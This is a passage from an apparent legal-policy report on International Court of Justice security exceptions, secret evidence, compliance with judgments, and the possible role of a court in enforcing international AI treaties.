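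### Frozen assets and sanctions

The United States tried to use the French precedent in the case about frozen Iranian assets. In 2012 President Obama had frozen the assets of Iran's government and financial institutions by executive order. American lawyers argued that the order countered Iran's arms trafficking, support for terrorism and missile programme, and that the Treaty of Amity gave each party "a wide discretion" over such measures.

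The International Court of Justice (2023) replied that the treaty with Djibouti contained the word "consider" and the Treaty of Amity did not, so the United States had to show that the order was necessary. The judges allowed that it might have some discretion, but said they could not rely on its assertions alone. The order's stated reasons were the practices of Iranian banks and weak controls on money laundering, and it did not mention security. This suggests that governments would be safer stating the security reason for a measure when they adopt it.

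The Treaty of Amity also allows measures "regulating the production of or traffic in arms", whether or not they are necessary. The United States argued that the asset freeze regulated Iran's arms traffic. The Court held that the clause covers only a state's regulation of its own arms production and trade, or of arms exports and imports between the two parties. A government can therefore lose under an exception that has no necessity test if judges read its scope narrowly.

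A different part of the treaty protected the United States much better. Iran's largest claim concerned its central bank's bonds in New York, which it valued at about $1.8 billion. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Rejects Iran's Bid to Release Assets Frozen by US*, the Court found that it had no jurisdiction over that claim because the treaty does not protect central banks, but it ordered the United States to compensate other Iranian companies and individuals.

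The sanctions case began in July 2018, after the United States left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and announced it would restore sanctions. That October the Court ordered the United States, as a provisional measure, to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and aviation safety equipment to Iran. Because the judges accepted that the security exception might cover some of the sanctions, they limited the order to goods they thought it could not plausibly cover.

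The case has been at the merits stage since 2021, and the Court appears not to have issued a final judgment by late 2026. It will have to interpret both the essential security clause and an exception for measures "relating to fissionable materials", the materials that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The United States says this exception covers every sanction aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, while Iran says it covers only trade and other economic activity involving the materials themselves. The Court read the arms clause narrowly in 2023, which suggests that Iran is more likely to win this point.

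### Choosing the words

Suppose Arland and Bremia agree to limit a weapon and to let the Court decide disputes about their treaty. Arland then refuses to let inspectors into a laboratory, saying that a visit would expose military secrets. The treaty's wording would determine how closely the Court could examine this refusal.

| Sample wording | What the judges could review |
|---|---|
| "This treaty does not preclude measures necessary to protect a party's essential security interests." | Whether the risk was reasonable and the refusal necessary, with Arland having to prove it |
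| "This treaty does not preclude measures that a party considers necessary to protect its essential security interests." | Whether Arland acted in good faith and for a reason that the clause covers |
| "The Court has no jurisdiction over measures that a party considers necessary to protect its essential security interests." | At most, whether Arland invoked the clause in good faith |

The result for the third wording is a prediction, because it is still unsettled whether self-judging limits on the Court's jurisdiction are valid. Some governments have tried to rule out even a review of good faith. Under the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, if a party invokes the security exception, the arbitrators "shall find that the exception applies".

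The second and third wordings both leave Arland nearly free of the Court, but they affect the treaty very differently. Under the second, Arland can lawfully refuse an inspection as long as it honestly thinks the inspection would harm its security. It could say that about every inspection, so the treaty would hardly bind it. Under the third, Arland is still obliged to allow the inspection. If it refuses, Bremia cannot get a judgment, but it can call the refusal a breach and respond to it.

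Arms control treaties usually put the self-judging element in the withdrawal clause instead. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party keeps the final say over its own security, but can exercise it only by openly leaving the treaty and explaining why.

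## Secret evidence and how the Court finds facts

When Djibouti sued France for the file on Bernard Borrel's death, the judges accepted without reading the file that it contained intelligence documents. If France had shown it to them, Djibouti would have received it too, because the Court's Statute entitles each side to a copy of every document the other produces. A government whose best evidence is secret must therefore either show it to its opponent or argue without it.

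### What the judges can ask for

The ICJ has no investigators and depends mainly on what the two governments file, such as official records, photographs, sworn statements and reports by UN bodies. Either side can call witnesses, and the other can cross-examine them, but the Court cannot force anyone to testify.

Under Article 49 of the Statute, the judges can call on a government to produce a document or explain something. If it refuses, the Court takes "formal note", but the Statute attaches no penalty. Under Article 50, the judges can appoint their own experts, but they have done so in only a handful of cases. They can also visit the place in dispute if the government there agrees. They first did so in 1997, when they toured the Danube dam works at issue between Hungary and Slovakia.

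The Court can hold hearings in private, but the opposing government still attends, as do up to seventeen judges of different nationalities. The Court has no settled procedure for evidence that only one side may see.

### How much proof is enough

A state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. The Statute doesn't say how convincing the proof must be, and the Court has described the standard differently from case to case.

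| Question | Standard | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Did Albania know of the mines in its waters? | Inferences that leave "no room for reasonable doubt" | Corfu Channel (1949) |
| Did the United States use force against Nicaragua? | "Convincing evidence" | Nicaragua (1986) |
| Did a state commit genocide? | "Fully conclusive" evidence | Bosnia (2007), Croatia (2015), Myanmar (2026) |
| Did it fail to prevent or punish genocide? | A high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation | Bosnia (2007), Myanmar (2026) |
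| How much does Uganda owe the Congo? | An approximate sum within the range the evidence suggests | Armed Activities (2022) |

*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) says the Court's "fully conclusive" standard is indistinguishable in practice from the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It predicts that the Court will apply the same standard to war crimes, since the judges have tied it to the seriousness of the charge and never confined it to genocide.

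The Court doesn't always state the standard of proof it is applying. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States had to show that Iran had laid the mine that struck its warship in 1988. It produced evidence that other mines from the area had serial numbers matching those of mines found on a captured Iranian minelayer. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and Judge Higgins complained that it had not said what would have been enough. A government would want to know the standard before deciding whether to reveal intelligence.

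### The British naval orders

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued, but Albania had most of the evidence about who laid the mines. The judges held that Albania's control of its coast did not shift the burden of proof but did allow Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, because a victim often cannot get direct proof from another state's territory.

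The International Court of Justice appointed naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands to answer eight technical questions, including whether anyone could have laid the mines without Albania knowing. After tests on the coast, the experts reported that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The Court concluded that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned the ships.

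Albania argued that the British ships had been on a hostile mission. A British document filed with the Court mentioned an order called XCU in a passage about studying Albania's defences at close range. The International Court of Justice (1949) asked for the order under Article 49, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The judges said they could not use the refusal to draw conclusions different from those the events supported. The ships had sailed with their guns pointing fore and aft, and the Court found their passage lawful.

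The Court thus drew inferences against Albania about matters within Albania's control, but drew none against Britain for withholding the naval order. The judges had independent evidence of how the ships behaved, but Albania's complaint was about the purpose of the voyage, and the order was probably the best evidence of that.

### The minutes that the Court did not request

Bosnia's genocide suit depended on what Belgrade had known and ordered. During the war, the Supreme Defence Council, which included the presidents of Yugoslavia, Serbia and Montenegro, directed the Yugoslav army. Serbia had given the council's minutes to the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on condition that it keep the sensitive passages secret, so Bosnia could get only redacted copies. Geoffrey Nice, who prosecuted the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević at the tribunal, later said that Serbia had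 sought the secrecy partly to protect itself in Bosnia's case.

Bosnia asked the ICJ to call for the full minutes, and Serbia replied that the missing passages were military secrets. The judges declined and explained in 2007 that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the criminal tribunal's public records. They noted Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions, but did not identify any they had drawn.

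The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the full minutes would probably have clarified both intent and Serbia's responsibility for the killers' acts. He argued that Serbia's refusal to provide them should have shifted the burden of proof or at least let the judges draw inferences more freely.

To prove Serbia responsible for committing genocide at Srebrenica, Bosnia had to show that the killers were in effect part of the Serbian state or had acted under its control. The criminal tribunal later used the minutes to try Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff. In 2011 the trial judges found that his army had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb forces, but did not find that he had effective control over the officers serving with them. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2013.

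The full minutes might therefore have helped Bosnia more with its alternative claim that Serbia was complicit. That claim failed because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's leaders knew, when they gave their support, that it would be used for genocide. Minutes of what those leaders told one another were an obvious place to look for evidence of that knowledge. Al-Khasawneh's argument is stronger, because the judges could have asked for the minutes and decided later what a refusal meant, as they had with Britain's orders.

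### Proving a case against an absent government

When the United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua had brought against it, it refused to present its secret intelligence in public or to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. A closed hearing would have met only the objection to public disclosure.

Nicaragua called five witnesses, among them David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Glennon, the law professor who later wrote about the American withdrawal. The judges also used American officials' public statements. They consulted a State Department pamphlet setting out the American case, although neither side had filed it.

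The judges disregarded witnesses' opinions and gave little weight to hearsay. They accepted press reports only as support for other evidence, because many reports can come from a single source. They treated ministers' statements with caution unless a minister admitted something that hurt his own side. Admissions counted against both governments. American officials' remarks helped prove the mining, and MacMichael's concession that arms had reached Salvadoran rebels through Nicaragua until early 1981 damaged the case of Nicaragua, which had called him as a witness.

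The Court found too little evidence that the arms shipments had continued after that. Judge Schwebel, who had questioned the witnesses closely, concluded that they had, and that Nicaragua had given the Court false testimony. American intelligence might have proved him right, but it probably would not have won the case for the United States, because the Court also held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack and so gives no right of self-defence.

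### Better evidence in the Congo and Myanmar cases

The Court had better evidence in 2005, when it decided the Congo's suit over Uganda's invasion. According to Akin, the judges were cautious about material that the parties had prepared for the case or that came from a single source. They preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge, and gave particular weight to admissions.

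Some of the most useful evidence came from Uganda. A Ugandan commission under the judge David Porter had questioned army officers about the looting of Congolese minerals, and the Court gave special attention to testimony that judges had tested by cross-examination. The Court also found that a Ugandan general had appointed a governor in the Congolese district of Ituri, which was clear evidence of occupation. But a government that expects a lawsuit might not hold such an inquiry or publish the results.

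The Court found it harder to decide what Uganda owed. In 2020 it appointed four experts, although Uganda objected that they would be proving the Congo's losses for it. The Congo sought reparation for 180,000 civilian deaths, and one expert estimated millions of excess deaths in the conflict. In 2022 the judges decided that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. They relied more heavily on the expert who had estimated the value of the looted minerals, which trade and production figures could help establish.

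In the Myanmar case, unlike for Srebrenica, the Court had no earlier criminal judgments to rely on. The Gambia relied heavily on a UN fact-finding mission that Myanmar had not allowed into the country. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes a dilemma for the judges, who had already used the mission's reports to justify interim orders but could not let investigators decide the case for them. One of Myanmar's representatives called the reports a "condemnation without trial", according to Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*. Courthouse News reported that Myanmar's lead counsel also told the judges not to assume that a private group's report proves whatever a party cites it for.

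Aceris Law explains that the judges considered the mission's factual reports generally reliable because its methods were sound and it had corroborated its findings, even though it required only reasonable grounds to believe them. The judges gave no weight to the mission's legal conclusions.

A second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, had collected evidence to the criminal standard, and the judges gave its material considerable weight. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, the Mechanism gave both sides forty witness statements, nine analytical reports, and notes of meetings with two military defectors. It shared information only with the provider's consent and blacked out details that could identify people at risk. The Court also heard witnesses in closed session. These measures protected survivors from reprisals while still letting Myanmar respond to what they said.

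Where Myanmar controlled the information, had kept investigators out or had failed to investigate, the Court allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", as it had with Albania. The Gambia still had to prove its case, but as Just Security had pointed out before the judgment, once the evidence suggested genocidal intent, Myanmar had to offer another explanation or accept a higher risk of losing.

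In January 2020 the Court had also ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence. Myanmar submitted twelve reports claiming, among other things, that it had done so, according to Eurasia Review's *Genocide Against The Rohingya*. The judges found that it had instead burned and bulldozed the sites of the attacks. WITNESS's *The truth cannot be erased* (2026) adds that the government built security bases on some of them. WITNESS, which trains people to film abuses, had helped Rohingya activists build an archive of more than 600 videos outside the government's reach. They recorded each video's source and gave it a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

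The Gambia won despite the breach of the preservation order, partly because hundreds of thousands of witnesses had escaped and satellites had photographed the burned villages. A secret weapons laboratory may have only a few dozen staff, none of whom has left the country, and nothing recognizable in satellite images. The Myanmar judgment is therefore only limited evidence that the Court could find the facts in an arms control case.

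### Other ways to handle secrets

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could order governments to hand over documents. In a 1997 decision about Croatian military records, its appeal judges suggested that a judge could examine sensitive papers in private, with only the government that owned them present. If the ICJ did the same, Bremia could lose to Arland because of papers it had never seen. Bremia could not point out a forgery or a bad translation, and would have little reason to accept the result.

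Some national courts partly answer this objection by appointing a lawyer with security clearance to see the secret evidence and challenge it for the excluded side. In Britain, this lawyer generally cannot discuss the evidence with the person concerned, who may be the only one able to explain it. Two states would also have to agree on who grants the clearance. Arland would probably not trust a lawyer whom Bremia's intelligence service had approved, and Bremia would object to one chosen by Arland.

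A neutral expert can sometimes review secret evidence on a tribunal's behalf. When Guyana took Suriname to arbitration over their maritime boundary, Suriname objected to Guyana seeing certain files in the Dutch archives. The arbitrators appointed a Belgian law professor, Hans van Houtte, to read the disputed files and decide which parts were relevant and could be disclosed. Those files were old diplomatic papers, and a government is much less likely to show an outsider how it intercepts a rival's communications. If the expert reports only a conclusion, the other side also cannot test it.

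Judges can also draw an adverse inference, which means treating a state's refusal to disclose evidence as a sign that the evidence would have hurt its case. The WTO's Appellate Body confirmed in 1999 that trade panels may do this. The inference can be wrong, because innocent governments keep secrets too.

| What Arland withholds | Chance of refusal if guilty | Chance of refusal if innocent | Chance of guilt after refusal |
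|---|---|---|---|
| Naval orders | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Access to a burned village | 95% | 20% | 67% |

Almost every navy would refuse to release its orders, so the refusal is very weak evidence of wrongdoing. An innocent government would have more reason to let investigators into the village, so refusing access is much stronger evidence. On this reasoning, the Court was right to give Britain's refusal little weight and Myanmar's more. But even a 67% probability is far below any standard the Court uses for a grave charge, so the applicant would still need other evidence.

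## Compliance and the Security Council

In *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*, Nicaragua's UN ambassador, Astorga (1986), asked the Security Council for an emergency meeting. Astorga invoked Article 94 of the UN Charter and complained that the United States had not complied with the Court's judgment of 27 June. No state had tried to enforce a final judgment this way before, and the Council has never voted on another such request.

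### What Article 94 allows

Only a party to the case can ask the Council to enforce a judgment under Article 94(2). The Council can then urge compliance, order it, or do nothing.

A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain essentially only when the Council votes under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement. Article 94 is in Chapter XIV, so a permanent member can veto the enforcement of a judgment against itself or a friendly state.

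Article 94(2) mentions judgments but not interim orders. The Court must notify the Council of its interim orders, but the Council has no duty to act on them. When Britain asked the Council in 1951 to act on an interim order against Iran, the Council postponed the debate until the Court had ruled on its own jurisdiction. The Court found in 1952 that it lacked jurisdiction.

### Nicaragua's attempt

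The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* lists two American vetoes of draft resolutions on the judgment, on 31 July and 28 October. Each time, eleven members voted in favour and three abstained. The October draft called for full and immediate compliance, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*, but threatened no sanctions.

The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986) records the reasons members gave for their votes. The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, said that the Court had lacked jurisdiction and that the draft resolution ignored Nicaragua's own responsibility for the conflict. Thailand abstained because it thought the Council would first have to find that the United States had failed in its obligations, which is a legal question. France and Britain also abstained. Britain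 called it presumptuous of Nicaragua to invoke the Charter selectively, but did not challenge the draft on legal grounds. Two American allies, Australia and Denmark, voted in favour.

The UN General Assembly's *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986) called for full and immediate compliance. It was adopted on 3 November by 94 votes to three, with 47 abstentions, but the Assembly cannot enforce a judgment. In 1988 a US federal appeals court dismissed a suit by Americans living in Nicaragua who wanted to use the judgment to stop the funding of the contras.

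Nicaragua still had its claim for compensation, which the Sandinistas put at $17 billion. After they lost the 1990 election, the assembly passed a law to preserve the claim, as Envío recounts. Nicaragua's National Assembly (1991) repealed it in June 1991. On 12 September the new government told the International Court of Justice that it renounced all further action, and the Court closed the case on 26 September in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1991). The Court never fixed a sum, although *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* refers to an award of $12 billion.

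Sojourners reported that Washington had pressed President Violeta Chamorro's government to drop the suit since she took office, and that international aid began to arrive within days of the withdrawal. In its letter, quoted in *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (1992), Nicaragua cited agreements with the United States on economic and technical development. The judgment may therefore have given Nicaragua some bargaining power, but Washington had backed Chamorro's election and would probably have helped her government anyway.

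### What the compliance studies count

In 2018 the Court's President, Abdulqawi Yusuf, called compliance with its judgments "nearly total". Webb quotes him in *Patience and Perseverance* and compares the main studies, which count different things. Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* asks whether a state accepted the judgment as final and reasonably performed its obligations in good faith. Llamzon's *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007) examines judgments after which the winning state alleged non-compliance. Jones's *Why Comply?* (2014) leaves out twelve cases that had no judgment on the merits when she finished writing in December 2010. Schulte's *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* also covers interim orders. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on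 Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers the Court and its predecessor, but only on those three subjects.

| Study | Rulings covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte | Judgments and interim orders | Largely positive for judgments, negative for interim orders |
| Paulson | Final judgments since 1987 | Five met with "less compliance" |
| Llamzon | Disputed final judgments since Nicaragua's | Almost all substantially obeyed, none openly defied |
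| Jones | Merits judgments since Nicaragua's | No lasting, outright defiance |
| *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* | 29 rulings | 25 obeyed, 3 obeyed after an appeal, 1 not obeyed |
| Webb | 20 final judgments over about a decade | 5 fully obeyed, 4 partly, 4 not at all; 5 required nothing |

The study of borders and rivers found a compliance rate of 97%. Of the thirteen recent judgments that Webb rates as fully, partly or not obeyed, only five (38%) were fully obeyed. Part of the difference arises because states can take years to comply. El Salvador and Honduras received their judgment in 1992 but didn't finish marking the border until 2006, so their case would have been counted as a failure in 2000.

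Some of Webb's ratings are also debatable. She counts Uganda as fully compliant because it paid the first of five instalments to the Congo. She counts Japan as non-compliant over whaling because it started a new Antarctic research hunt, although it had ended the one the Court ruled against. States do not always accept border rulings either. Kenya rejected the 2021 judgment on its sea boundary with Somalia.

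### Why the rate may mislead

*Facing a Blow to Sovereignty Why Comply* (2018) cites the Israeli lawyer Yuval Shany's objection that states might bring only disputes that are easy to resolve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 ordinary disputes and 50 vital ones, and that losing states would obey 95% of judgments in ordinary disputes and 40% in vital ones. If the Court hears every ordinary dispute but only five vital ones, states obey 97 of 105 judgments, or 92%. If it hears all the disputes, they obey 115 of 150, or 77%. The rate is lower in the second case because the Court hears more vital disputes, even though states are just as likely to obey in each type of dispute.

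Judge Oda thought that states would obey the Court's judgments when both had agreed to go to court and resist when one had sued the other. Llamzon tested this and found that the basis of jurisdiction predicts compliance poorly. Cameroon sued Nigeria against Nigeria's will, but Nigeria eventually gave up the territory it lost. El Salvador and Honduras went to court by agreement and quarrelled over the result for years.

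This is good evidence against Oda's view but does not address Shany's. Even a reluctant respondent has usually accepted a clause or declaration that covers the dispute. Governments that expect to defy a judgment on their security can refuse consent beforehand, which keeps their cases out of the statistics. A government therefore can't use a 90% compliance rate to predict how China or the United States would treat an adverse ruling on its own weapons.

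### Final judgments in security cases

In December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the ships and sailors lost in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused, and Britain blocked the return of Albanian gold that German forces had looted and the Allies had recovered. This gold was the subject of the 1954 Monetary Gold case. After communist rule ended in Albania, the two governments settled. Albania paid $2 million in 1996, less than the award had been worth in 1949, and got the gold back. The gold and the change of government explain the payment better than respect for the Court does, but the judgment gave Britain a fixed debt to bargain with.

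In an interim order of December 1979 and again in its judgment of May 1980, the Court ordered Iran to release the American hostages in Tehran. Iran ignored both rulings. In January 1980 the Soviet Union vetoed Security Council sanctions against Iran. Iran freed the last 52 hostages on 20 January 1981 under an agreement that Algeria brokered. By then the United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets and Iraq had invaded Iran. As part of the agreement, the United States dropped its claim for reparation at the Court.

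In February 1994, the Court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a desert region that Libya had occupied since 1973. Webb recounts that Libya first rejected the judgment and reportedly sent more troops, but then negotiated a withdrawal and completed it that May under UN observation. Libya had already lost a war to Chad in 1987 and was under UN sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing, so it had reasons to avoid another confrontation. Later reports described Libyan nationals and Libyan-backed rebels in the strip. Paulson suggests that Libya might have felt more pressure to stay out if other governments had praised its withdrawal.

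The Bakassi dispute is the strongest evidence in the Court's favor. In October 2002 the judges awarded the oil-rich peninsula to Cameroon, and Nigeria, whose army was much stronger, at first would not accept the ruling. The UN set up a joint commission, and in 2006 the two presidents signed a withdrawal agreement, witnessed by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, that gave the Nigerians living there a transitional period. Nigerian troops left that August, and Cameroon took full control in 2008. Outside pressure and four years of diplomacy did much to bring about the withdrawal, but the diplomats were carrying out the Court's decision rather than seeking a compromise. This is close to what Ginsburg and McAdams's theory predicts.

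Other losing states have complied when they wanted something from the winner or its supporters. In 2007 the Court ordered Serbia to hand over Ratko Mladić, the general accused of the Srebrenica genocide, to the UN tribunal. Serbia arrested him in 2011, when the European Union was requiring his transfer before Serbia could progress towards membership. In September 2022 Uganda began paying the $325 million that the Court had awarded the Congo. Their armies were fighting a rebel group together at the time, and the award was much easier to accept than the more than $11 billion the Congo had asked for.

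Compliance also depends on how much a judgment requires of a state. Nicaragua withdrew its troops from a small piece of Costa Rican territory after a 2015 judgment and paid $378,890.59 in compensation in 2018. Yusuf cited this payment as an example of good compliance, but making it is hardly comparable to stopping a war.

### Interim orders during a war

Until the LaGrand judgment of 2001, governments could argue that interim orders were not binding. The United States executed Walter LaGrand, a German, in 1999 despite an order to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. Schulte found poor compliance with interim orders, mostly in cases from that period, although she also found that applicants sometimes gained something from an order that the other side did not fully obey. Compliance has remained a problem since 2001, even though the Court has settled that the orders are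 binding.

In 2022, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. Webb quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, who rejected the order on the ground that it required the parties' consent: "There can be no consent here". Russia kept fighting and later claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions. In January 2024, in a separate case that Ukraine had brought against Russia, the Court held that Russia had broken a 2017 order not to aggravate their dispute, but it imposed no penalty beyond that finding.

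In 2020, the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report regularly. The government issued directives to officials and soldiers and filed its reports, which was the easiest part of the order to obey, but the judges later found that it had destroyed evidence. In its July 2022 *Statement on the ICJ’s Rejection of Preliminary Objections in Rohingya Genocide Case*, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect said that Myanmar had failed to protect the Rohingya, and attributed this to weak outside pressure on both the civilian government and the junta that replaced it.

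In January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts, allow aid into Gaza and report within a month. It ordered more aid by land in March and restricted the Rafah offensive in May. Israel filed a report and announced new aid routes in early April, but President Biden had just threatened to change American policy because an Israeli strike had killed seven aid workers. His threat explains the timing of the announcement better than the Court's March order, issued a week earlier. In March 2025 Israel stopped all aid for about eleven weeks.

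Israeli forces also stayed in Rafah. Israel and several of the judges read the May order as forbidding only operations that could destroy the Palestinians as a group, not the whole offensive. Vague wording may win more judges' votes, but it lets the respondent claim that it is complying. At the Security Council, Algeria had sought to give effect to the January order with a draft ceasefire resolution, but the United States vetoed it on 20 February. Thirteen members voted for the draft, and Britain abstained.

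### Whether disobeyed rulings still matter

In 2000 Oda warned that repeated disregard of the Court's rulings would "impair the dignity of the Court" and raise doubts about its role. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* argues, by contrast, that the judgment keeps its legal force and its value as an authoritative condemnation despite the American veto, though it concedes that a state should not be judge in its own cause. Defiance has not stopped states from suing since 1986, but this shows only that applicants find the Court useful, not that respondents obey it.

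The best evidence of indirect effects comes from Gaza. In February 2024 the Belgian region of Wallonia suspended two licences to export gunpowder to Israel, citing the Court's January order as one reason. The Japanese company Itochu cited the same order when it ended a partnership with the Israeli arms maker Elbit. Neither decision limited Israel's weapons supply much, since most of it came from the United States, but both harmed Israeli interests without a Security Council vote.

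Suits in national courts have had mixed results. In 2004 Oklahoma's governor spared a Mexican prisoner from execution, partly because of the Court's judgment that year on Mexican prisoners in the United States. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that American courts did not have to apply that judgment, and Texas executed another of the prisoners. On 31 January 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a case challenging American support for Israel because it raised a political question, but he cited the Court in calling it plausible that Israel's conduct amounted to genocide. This overstated the Court's order, which found only that the rights South Africa claimed for the Palestinians were plausible.

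The evidence that rulings lead to sanctions is much weaker. Western governments had frozen Russia's central bank reserves more than two weeks before the Court's 2022 order, and the United States had sanctioned Myanmar's top generals before The Gambia sued. In both cases, governments acted on what they already knew about the violence.

### Myanmar after the 2026 judgment

Myanmar's government called the genocide judgment of November 2026 unfair, but its foreign ministry promised to continue repatriating refugees "as and when situations permit", according to Khaleej Times' *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling is 'not fair'* (2026). On 25 November President Min Aung Hlaing said that Myanmar would act as a responsible country but would not comply with requirements "it considered inappropriate", The Straits Times' *Myanmar will not comply with ‘inappropriate’ parts of genocide ruling*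 reports. He did not say which requirements he meant. He commanded the army in 2017, so the order to investigate and punish suspects could apply to him.

Even a willing government would struggle to carry out the order on returns. Regan points out in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, controls most of Rakhine state, including the areas along the Bangladeshi border. Passing laws and paying compensation depend more on the government's own choices. The Court has not yet set the amount of compensation.

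The Gambia may go to the Security Council under Article 94(2), but two permanent members have signalled doubts. The Straits Times' *Myanmar says UN court ruling finding it responsible for Rohingya genocide ‘unfair’* quotes China's foreign ministry on "jurisdiction overreach" and the US State Department on the need to prevent "politicisation" of the Court. Regan adds that in October the American ambassador to the UN had warned that a lower threshold for genocide could be used against American soldiers. Neither government has said it would veto a resolution. A draft that only called on Myanmar to comply would be as mild as the one that failed in 1986, but this time no permanent member would be voting on a judgment against itself.

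## What role a court could have in an AI agreement

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the text does not mention the ICJ. The treaty also does not cover national defence, and it lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security. A dispute about military AI could therefore hardly arise under the treaty, even if it gave a court jurisdiction.

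### What the draft treaties provide

Private authors have drafted treaties that would bind armed forces too. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on any AI system, civilian or military, that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations to develop. Limiting these operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps, is a rough way to limit how capable a system becomes. The proposed treaty's article on disputes closely resembles the Council of Europe's. States would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI developers, each have a veto.

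A later draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It also limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, though it counts them slightly differently, and it creates an agency with a fifteen-member council. The Security Council's permanent members have seats on this council but no veto. If Bremia suspected Arland of breaking the limit, the procedure would run as follows:

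1. Bremia notifies Arland, the council and the agency's director-general.
2. Arland acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If Bremia is not satisfied, it can ask the council for help or for a surprise inspection. An inspection needs a majority of the council, and Arland must then grant access within 24 hours.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make Arland give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

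No court appears at any step. If Anyone Builds It mentions the ICJ once in its notes on precedents, apparently in describing the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on going to court by mutual consent. It halves that convention's ten-day deadline for answering questions because digital developments spread so quickly, and it adds that even five days may be too long.

The draft also has a gap because inspectors need Arland's approval. Arland could delay an inspection by objecting to them unless the agency already had a list of people Arland had accepted.

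*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states enforce treaties by building AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. The article argues that governments could then trust each other's agents with less intrusive monitoring. Because obeying a treaty depends on how it is interpreted, the article also considers special rules of interpretation and special tribunals for such treaties. The proposal covers only the agents that a state chooses to build this way, and leaves open how rivals would know that the state had not also built agents without this constraint.

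### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No government has adopted any of these drafts. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a list from China's foreign ministry. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

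President Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. A court could do little with such a promise, because the only record of it is a television interview given by one side.

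Neither president seems ready to go much further. Trump said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

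The leaders of the United States, China and Russia dislike international courts. On 19 November, the day of the Myanmar judgment, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin declared that the International Criminal Court and other international bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to Anews' *UN defends International Criminal Court as ‘crucial’ for international justice* (2026). An AI agreement that needs all three governments is therefore very unlikely to begin with a strong court.

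### Six possible roles

| Role of the Court | Who can start proceedings | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Referral by agreement | Both states together | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Advisory opinions | The agency's council | Chemical Weapons Convention, Test Ban Treaty |
| Appeal from the council | Either side in the dispute | Aviation treaty of 1944 |
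| Compulsory jurisdiction over the agency's workings | Any member | Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Compulsory jurisdiction over breach | Any member | Genocide Convention |

States could also send disputes to arbitrators or to a standing panel of technical experts.

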